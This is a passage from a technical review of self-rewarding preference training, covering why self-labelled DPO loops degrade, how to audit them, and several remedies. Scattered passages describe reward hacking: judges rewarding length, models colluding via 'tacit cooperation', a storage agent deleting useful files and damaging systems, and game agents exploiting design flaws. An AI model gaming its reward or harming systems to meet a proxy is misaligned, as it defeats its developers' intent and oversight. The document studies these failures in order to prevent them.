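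If a loop does not collapse in two to four rounds, that is therefore some evidence that it is safe for that long, but only weak evidence about longer training. The majority-reward run, for example, would have looked like a clear success at step 300. The strength of the evidence depends on how early unstable loops usually collapse. Suppose half of all loops are stable and half eventually collapse. If only 20 percent of the unstable loops collapse within four rounds, surviving four rounds raises the chance that a loop is stable from 50 to about 56 percent. If 80 percent collapse that early, the chance rises to 83 percent. Nobody has measured these proportions for self-labelled DPO.

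Short experiments are more informative if they measure label accuracy directly. In Zhou's runs, accuracy on the test questions stayed flat while the labels became almost useless, so test accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Studies of open-ended writing usually have to rely on another language model to check labels, and that model may share the judge's errors.

Researchers can also hide a decline by stopping training early. Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2 to help choose when to stop each round. Shafayat and colleagues found that holding back 1 percent of the DAPO dataset, with true answers, was enough to find a stopping point near the peak. Such outside checks are sensible, but a model selected with one is not evidence that the loop would have stayed stable without it.

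### What published evaluations establish

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined how well researchers test claims about repeated improvement. Among papers that mention recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements help it make further ones, they found 114 studies that had run and evaluated a self-improvement loop. Of these, 90 described their own system as recursive self-improvement.

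Of those 90 studies, 60 percent tested the final system on tasks that were not used to select it. Only 22 percent ran the whole loop at least twice and checked the results outside the loop. Most of the literature therefore provides stronger evidence that one final system improved than that the process would work again. Repeated runs can disagree, as in Zhou's Gemma experiment, where two of the five runs gave the opposite impression from the other three.

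Even these percentages may be too high. A language model helped code the papers, and a person independently coded a random sample of 30. When the two disagreed, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 cases. With the corrected codes, the shares in the sample were 45 percent for separate test tasks and 14 percent for repeated runs. Most of the papers also date from 2026 and describe many kinds of system, so the figures don't measure standards in preference training alone.

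#### How a useless loop can appear to improve

The audit also explains how selection can create a false gain. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes, none of which has a real effect, and keeps a change whenever it beats the best score so far. It will accept about four by chance. If the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the final score will be about 5 points above the first on average. Many of the headline results of Srivastava and colleagues are the best of six test scores, so they have a smaller bias of the same kind.

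Fresh test questions remove this bias, but they don't help if the evaluator shares the judge's errors. Chen and colleagues describe the shared part with a coefficient $\lambda$, which is 0 if the evaluator has none of the judge's bias and 1 if it has all of it. On average,

$$\text{measured gain} = \text{true gain} + \lambda \times \text{increase in the judge's bias}.$$

For example, suppose training makes answers longer, which adds 10 points to the judge's scores without improving quality. If an outside evaluator shares half of that bias, its scores will rise by 5 points. Using a model from a different company doesn't guarantee a low $\lambda$, as Zhou's results with Llama and Gemma show.

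#### Testing whether the judge has improved

A rising score can't show that a self-rewarding model has become a better judge, because the policy and the judge change together. The policy may improve quickly because its judge is better or because it has reached a stage where improvement is easy.

Chen and colleagues recommend applying the earlier and later versions of the improvement process to the same starting system with the same budget. Only four of the 26 studies that claimed a better process did this.

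To test whether later judges give more useful labels in self-rewarding DPO, researchers could have the first- and third-round judges label the same set of answers from one policy. They would then train one copy of the policy on each set of labels and compare the copies using ground truth. J-Zero makes a similar comparison between a trained judge and a frozen one, but each version trained its own Solver for ten rounds. The comparison therefore measures the value of updating the judge over a whole run, not how much better the later judge's labels were for the same policy.

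## Methods for keeping the labels reliable

Repeated self-labelling can fail because the labels are noisy, because the two answers in a pair become too alike, or because the judge makes the same mistake every time. Most remedies address only one of these problems. A model can detect noise and similarity on its own, for example by ranking the same answers twice or measuring how much they differ. It can't detect a consistent mistake this way, because its own checks may repeat it.

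### Softening uncertain labels: CREAM

Ordinary DPO treats every label as certain, even when the two answers are about equally good. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, reduce this overconfidence by comparing how the model ranks answers before and after its latest round of training. They use the implicit reward, measured against the original model, because written judgements worked poorly in models of about 7 billion parameters. Each round has four steps:

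1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt and ranks them.
2. The model from the previous round ranks the same answers.
3. The method measures how well the two rankings agree, averaged over all prompts.
4. The best and worst answers in the current ranking form a preference pair, and the average agreement sets the strength of the label.

For each prompt $x$, agreement is measured by Kendall's $\tau_x$, the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The consistency rate for the round is

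$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\frac{\tau_x+1}{2},$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts. This is simply the average share of pairs that keep their order. Five answers make ten pairs, so if eight keep their order, $\tau_x$ is 0.6 and the prompt contributes 0.8. Training then uses each pair in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

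With $C=1$, this is ordinary DPO, whose loss always decreases as the gap in implicit reward widens. With a smaller $C$, the loss is lowest when the gap equals $\log\frac{C}{1-C}$, which is 0.99 for $C=0.73$ and 2.44 for $C=0.92$. If $C$ is below 0.5, the loss is lowest when the answer labelled as worse has the higher implicit reward.

#### Results on small models

The researchers trained versions of Llama-3 and Llama-2 with about 7 billion parameters on prompts from Open Assistant and five question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average percent accuracy on the benchmarks' test questions. In this experiment, plain self-rewarding also used the implicit reward. The outside labels came from a separate reward model, supplemented by the benchmarks' correct answers.

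| Model and labels | Supervised model | DPO round 1 | DPO round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, plain self-rewarding | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| Llama-3, CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 |
| Llama-3, outside labels | 80.24 | 83.09 | 82.12 |
| Llama-2, plain self-rewarding | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| Llama-2, CREAM | 49.35 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
| Llama-2, outside labels | 49.35 | 58.86 | 59.35 |

CREAM improved Llama-3 and scored higher than training on outside labels. With Llama-2, it mostly prevented a decline. Plain self-rewarding lost more than 9 points, while CREAM gained about 1, far less than the 10 points gained with outside labels. Zhaoyang Wang and colleagues report that CREAM also helped prevent decline when they ran more rounds.

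The reason for CREAM's advantage is less clear. The method relies on the idea that two models are likely to disagree about a pair of answers of similar quality. But the formula averages agreement over all prompts, so a near-tie and an obvious choice get labels of the same strength. With Llama-3, the best fixed value of $C$ the researchers tried reached 81.29 percent, about 2 points below the full method. The full method also uses only one value per round, so its advantage must come from changing that value between rounds, from setting it more precisely, or from chance.

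#### Agreement can exceed accuracy

With CREAM, successive models ranked answers much more consistently. After the second DPO round, the new model and its predecessor ordered 92 percent of answer pairs the same way, compared with 46 percent in plain self-rewarding. Some of this increase is expected, because softer labels change the model less.

Ranking accuracy was higher than with plain self-rewarding but did not exceed 70 percent. If two models agree on 92 percent of pairs and each is right on 70 percent of the same pairs, both are wrong on 26 percent. CREAM would then fail to detect nearly all of each model's mistakes. The researchers measured agreement and accuracy on different sets of pairs, so this example only illustrates how high consistency can hide many errors.

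For example, a judge that always prefers longer answers orders every pair the same way in both rounds, so $C$ is 1 and CREAM trains on its labels at full strength. An outside comparison could help. When the researchers replaced the previous model's ranking with one based on outside labels, Llama-2's first-round average rose from 48.8 to 50.2 percent, but Llama-3's barely changed.

*CREAM* also proves that the basic loop, without softened labels, converges. The labelling step chooses the labels that best fit the current model, and the training step fits the model to those labels, so neither step raises the loss. The proof does not show that the labels are correct.

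### Training two scores to agree: SCIR

CREAM compares the same kind of score from two rounds. Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR) instead compares a model's written scores with its implicit rewards. Zhou and colleagues built SCIR after finding that the two disagreed on about half of a model's pairs.

For each pair of answers, the implicit reward gives a probability $P$ that the first is better. The model also reads both answers and names the better one, which gives a second probability, $Q$. To reduce the effects of wording and position, $Q$ is the average over two grading prompts and both orders of the answers. Training then does two things at every step:

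- If either score is more than 70 percent confident in one of the answers, a consistency loss pulls the other score towards the same preference.
- If both scores prefer the same answer, the pair also trains the policy through DPO. If they disagree, DPO skips it.

When $P$ is the confident score, the consistency loss for $Q$ is a KL divergence plus an entropy term, which discourages verdicts near 50 percent. Together they reduce to

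$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + H(Q) = -Q\log P - (1-Q)\log(1-P),$$

with $P$ held fixed. This is a straight line in $Q$, so its lowest point is at complete certainty, not at $Q=P$. If $P$ is 0.9, the loss pushes $Q$ towards 1, even if $Q$ began at 0.4 and was right. A confident mistake in one score can therefore overwrite a correct but hesitant verdict in the other.

#### Results by round

Each round used 4,000 prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

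| Model and labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, written scores | 10.65 | 12.58 | 11.37 | 10.74 |
| Mistral-7B, implicit reward | 10.66 | 10.43 | 12.52 | 14.15 |
| Mistral-7B, separate reward model | 10.18 | 12.09 | 14.09 | 15.91 |
| Mistral-7B, SCIR | 10.81 | 14.51 | 18.49 | 24.92 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, written scores | 23.52 | 26.74 | 24.82 | 24.01 |
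| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SCIR | 22.06 | 28.81 | 34.83 | 35.02 |

SCIR improved both models substantially, though the instruction-tuned model gained almost nothing in the third round. Accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed for either model.

In addition to using agreement, SCIR relabels pairs during training, adjusts the reference model and penalises length in the later rounds. When the researchers removed one component at a time from Mistral-7B's third round, the win rate fell by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Even the weakest version improved on the second round by almost 4 points, so no single component explains the gain.

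There is also some evidence that the labels improved. On RewardBench, labels were more accurate for pairs on which both scores agreed than labels from either score alone. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the accuracy of these agreed labels rose over the rounds with SCIR but gradually fell with plain self-rewarding. But RewardBench uses a fixed set of answers, so these results don't show how accurately the model labelled its own latest samples.

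#### When both scores are wrong

Filtering for agreement between two scores helps when they make different mistakes. If each score is right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, 84 percent of the labels they agree on are right. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every pair, and filtering leaves accuracy at 70 percent.

Training two scores to agree raises their agreement but can make it weaker evidence of accuracy, because one score may have only learned to match the other. Both scores may also favor longer answers, so SCIR needs a separate length penalty. Even with this penalty, Mistral-7B's average answer on AlpacaEval grew from 953 to 1,941 characters. The win rates in the table adjust for length, so length alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, but the consistency loss doesn't measure whether the extra text is useful.

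### Keeping a difference within each pair: Temporal Self-Rewarding

More accurate labels don't help much if the chosen and rejected answers differ little. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding and had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers in each round. The average gap between the two scores shrank to about a ninth of what it was at first, and the model's internal representations of the two answers became more similar.

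Yidong Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, the two answers' opposing contributions to the DPO gradient cancel more as their representations converge. Two equally good answers shouldn't change the model much, so a small gradient is sometimes appropriate. It becomes a problem when the model could still improve but its own samples no longer show how.

Their method takes the two halves of a pair from different stages of training:

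1. The current model and the original supervised model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The original model's worst answer becomes the rejected one, unless the current model wrote something that scored as low or lower.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers.
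4. The current model scores these too. If the best of them beats the chosen answer, it takes its place.
5. DPO trains the current model, not the temporary one, on the updated pairs.

Each round therefore needs two DPO runs, so the researchers compared two rounds of their method with four ordinary rounds. The table gives raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
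|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 5.96 | 10.99 | 15.71 | 17.08 | 19.69 |
| Rejected answers from the original model | 5.96 | 11.61 | 19.69 | 27.20 | 29.06 |
| Full method | 5.96 | 19.07 | 29.44 | – | – |

Most of the benefit came from the old rejected answers. With the same number of DPO runs, adding the future model raised the final win rate by only 0.4 points, but it raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.7 to 27.9 percent and the Arena-Hard score from 13.4 to 14.6. Plain self-rewarding's best results on those two measures were 19.9 percent and 9.4.

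The advantage over plain self-rewarding in length-controlled win rate was 12.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 3.1 points for Llama-3.1-70B and close to zero for Llama-3.2-3B. These comparisons use each method's best round, which favours methods whose scores vary more.

Pairing new answers with old ones keeps the two answers in each pair distinct, but it reintroduces the stale data that iterative DPO was meant to remove. The old answers also differ from the new ones in every way that training has changed the model. If training has made answers longer, many pairs will contrast a long new answer with a short old one, and DPO will reinforce length along with any improvement in quality.

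The method still depends on the current model's judgement. Both plain self-rewarding and the temporal version improved when the researchers used a separate judge, AutoJ-13B. The researchers acknowledge that their method would stop working if self-rewarding produced no improvement, because the future model's responses would then be no better than the current model's.

### Restarting a stalled model: Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization

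A different kind of stagnation affects self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a form of iterative DPO that always labels a human-written answer as chosen and the model's own as rejected. In *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, Yang, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained this way hardly changed after the first round, with the log-probabilities of its answers distributed almost identically from one round to the next. The fixed labels were also unreliable, since GPT-4o-mini rated around 30 percent of the model's answers at least as highly as the human ones.

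DNPO uses GPT-4o-mini to score both answers from 0 to 100 and treats the higher-scoring one as the chosen answer. It also uses a small trainable network to add noise to the reference model's predictions for the rejected answer. The network learns to narrow the gap in implicit reward between the two answers, while the policy learns to widen it.

DPO gives more weight to pairs with a smaller scaled margin, so reducing the margin from 4 to 1 makes a pair's weight about 15 times as large.

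Yang and colleagues attribute the stagnation to a large gap in log-probability between human and generated answers at the start of a round. Their loss doesn't support this explanation, because the policy and the reference model are identical at that point, which makes the margin zero however large the gap is. The noise could still help later in the round, once the policy has learned to distinguish the two kinds of text and the weights have fallen.

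DNPO's gains were modest but continued for longer than SPIN's. Llama-3.2-3B initially averaged 51.4 percent across six benchmarks, and one round of SPIN raised this to 51.6. Three rounds of DNPO then gave 52.3, 52.5 and 52.8 percent, while three more of SPIN gave 51.9, 51.8 and 51.7. Zephyr-7B reached 61.2 percent with DNPO and stayed near 58.6 with SPIN. In the first round after the shared start, Zephyr averaged 59.0 percent with SPIN, 59.7 with relabelling alone, 60.2 with noise alone and 60.4 with both.

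DNPO uses human answers and an outside judge, so it isn't a closed self-labelling loop. That judge can also be wrong. In one example that the paper presents as an improvement, a prompt asked for a description of a wooden wine box but gave no details. SPIN's model replied that it didn't have them, while DNPO's model invented the box's dimensions, hinged lid and felt lining. Rewarding answers like DNPO's would teach a model to make things up.

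DNPO and Temporal Self-Rewarding are consistent with each other because they change different gaps. Temporal Self-Rewarding widens a gap to preserve the difference in quality between two answers. DNPO narrows a gap to keep the policy from separating the answers so easily that it stops learning from them.

### Outside anchors for shared errors

Neither consistency nor variety can correct a mistake that affects all of a model's scores. Debate may expose some of these mistakes, but debaters that are copies of one model can miss the same ones. Correcting them reliably requires information from outside the training loop.

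The most direct method is to verify a small share of the answers. In the experiments by Rentschler and Roberts, verifying 1 percent was enough to prevent most of the decline. For a round of 5,000 prompts, that would mean verifying 50 answers, though other systems may need more.

Another option is to mix older pairs with reliable labels into each round, as DICE does. This reduces a bias without removing it. Suppose the model's own labels always favour the longer answer, while human labels favour it 60 percent of the time. In an equal mixture, the longer answer wins 80 percent of the time. The DPO loss is then lowest when the gap in implicit reward between the longer and shorter answers is about 1.39, whereas training on the model's labels alone would keep widening the gap. But the policy still learns to favour length more strongly than people do.

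Developers can also keep retraining the judge on tasks with checkable answers. In each round, the policy attempts some mathematics or programming problems, and the judge grades the solutions. Developers check these grades against the correct answers or program tests, then train the judge on these cases before using it again to label open-ended answers. Because the solutions come from the latest policy, the judge's training data includes new kinds of mistake as they appear.

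This training may not carry over to open-ended tasks. A judge that learns to find errors in proofs may still prefer flattering essays. Skill may not even carry over within mathematics, since Garg and colleagues found a model that was nearly perfect on one benchmark's pairs and no better than chance on another's. Developers would therefore still have to check the judge's open-ended labels against human labels.

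An anchor can also go into the judge's prompt. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), which trains a critic alongside an agent, gives the critic the official score for each attempt and tells it to base its advice strictly on that score. This limits the critic's drift toward praising failed work, but only on tasks with an official score.

### Does selection have to come from outside?

Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, argue that outside information is essential. A model has no built-in way to distinguish good training data from bad, they reason, and coherent answers aren't necessarily true. A second model doesn't solve the problem, because such pairs "tend to regress into reward hacking via tacit cooperation". They conclude that the signal used to select training data must meet three conditions:

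1. It is external to the model's internal representations.
2. It depends on the consequences of the model's actions.
3. The model can't easily manipulate it, or gains nothing by doing so.

#### The storage experiment

In a test of the idea, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote and ran code to find and free storage space in a network of simulated Linux systems. The researchers trained it only on attempts that produced a net gain in space, and gave every step of a successful attempt equal credit. They found supervised fine-tuning on these attempts more stable than DPO, PPO or GRPO.

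In one series of models, each new version trained on all the data collected so far. In separate test runs, the average space taken over per run was 5.2 gigabytes for the untrained model and 18.1 for the first trained version. The next seven versions stayed between 19.9 and 21.4 gigabytes, and the last, after 12 rounds of training, reached 25.6. The largest gain came in the first round, as it did in many self-labelled loops, but the model didn't collapse.

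#### Evidence from closed loops

Closed loops can improve without outside selection, and several have. The clearest example is the run by Shafayat and colleagues with fixed majority labels, which came entirely from the model's own preferences. Accuracy rose in that run and did not collapse.

A second model can help. J-Zero's scores rose for ten rounds with a trained judge, and a critic kept accuracy near its peak in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues. Those judges had outside information from curated preferences or earlier training, but nothing external tested their verdicts during the loop.

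The argument is more convincing when applied to unlimited improvement. Gains from training on majority labels and on debate labels levelled off within a few rounds, as one would expect if these methods mainly help a model use what it already knows. Once a model reliably gives its best answers, it needs something that can show some of them are wrong in order to improve further.

Outside selection doesn't guarantee good labels either. Free storage is itself a proxy for what people want from a computer system, although Dodgson and colleagues say their design makes proxy optimisation impossible. Deleting a useful file also frees space, and the agent sometimes damaged the simulated systems so badly that the researchers had to replace them. An earlier study, *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021), selected agents in simple games only for survival.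 Some agents survived by exploiting flaws in the games' design.

In preference training, the three conditions are easiest to meet for programming, where a developer can run the code against hidden tests. An essay has no comparable outcome to measure, and although readers can judge it, a model can learn to manipulate them too.

### Auditing a round

No remedy removes every kind of error, so developers need to check each round's labels before training on them. Four checks together can distinguish between most of the failures described so far. Each check should use new pairs that the latest policy produced in the same way as the training data.

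#### Held-out ground truth

On tasks with checkable answers, developers can compare the labels with correct answers that neither the policy nor the judge has seen. They should record how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, because a judge that approves almost everything can still have high overall accuracy. They should also measure how much more accurate the accepted answers are than the full set of answers. In Chenyu Zhou's experiment, this difference almost disappeared, which would have been a clear reason to stop training.

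The sample has to be large enough to detect a change in label accuracy. If labels are about 70 percent accurate, checking 200 pairs in each of two rounds gives a standard error of 4.6 points for the difference in accuracy between rounds, so a real fall of 5 points could easily be missed. With 1,500 pairs per round, the standard error is 1.7 points.

#### Blind human comparison

For open-ended answers, people should compare the two responses in random order, without seeing the judge's label, its explanation or which model wrote each response. Two people should independently compare some of the pairs. If they agree on only 75 percent of those pairs, a judge that agrees with one person 73 percent of the time may be doing about as well as anyone could.

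A model can help with this work if developers also limit what it knows. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) includes a grading prompt with instructions for the judge to assess one criterion at a time without guessing whether the whole attempt succeeded. The judge must quote the exact step for any violation it finds, so a person can quickly check whether the evidence is real.

#### Length-matched pairs

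To detect whether a judge relies on length, developers should also calculate label accuracy on pairs of answers that are nearly equal in length and on pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer.

Someone who looks only at the raw win rate may keep training a model while its length-controlled win rate falls. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with plain self-rewarding, Mistral-7B-Instruct's raw win rate rose from 26.1 to 28.4 percent between the first and third rounds, but its length-controlled rate fell from 26.7 to 24.0 percent. Its average answer grew from 1,916 to 2,871 characters over the same period.

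#### A frozen earlier judge

Keeping a copy of the first judge makes it possible to separate changes in the judge from changes in the answers. Both judges score answers to the same prompts from the original and current policies. Suppose the average scores are:

| Answers | Original judge | Current judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Current policy | 3.9 | 4.4 |

The score in the loop has risen from 3.6 to 4.4. Of this 0.8-point rise, 0.5 comes from a more generous judge, since the current judge gives higher scores even to the original answers. The other 0.3 comes from the new answers. Developers need ground truth or blind human comparison to tell whether those answers are better or just more convincing, because the frozen judge can't distinguish the two.

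#### Using the results

An audit is more useful if later rounds reuse its findings. *Reward Engine* (2026), a system for agents that use software tools, tests its reward on counterexamples before using it. Any repair must also pass the cases collected so far, and the reward then stays fixed while in use. A self-rewarding loop could similarly add each wrong label found in an audit to a permanent test for the judge. A new judge would label data only after passing both this test and a fresh sample, since a judge can learn the old cases without improving on new ones.

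Developers should set the limits for stopping before training begins. If they also use audit results to choose between versions of a model, they need another set of prompts, not used for any of these decisions, to measure the final model's quality.
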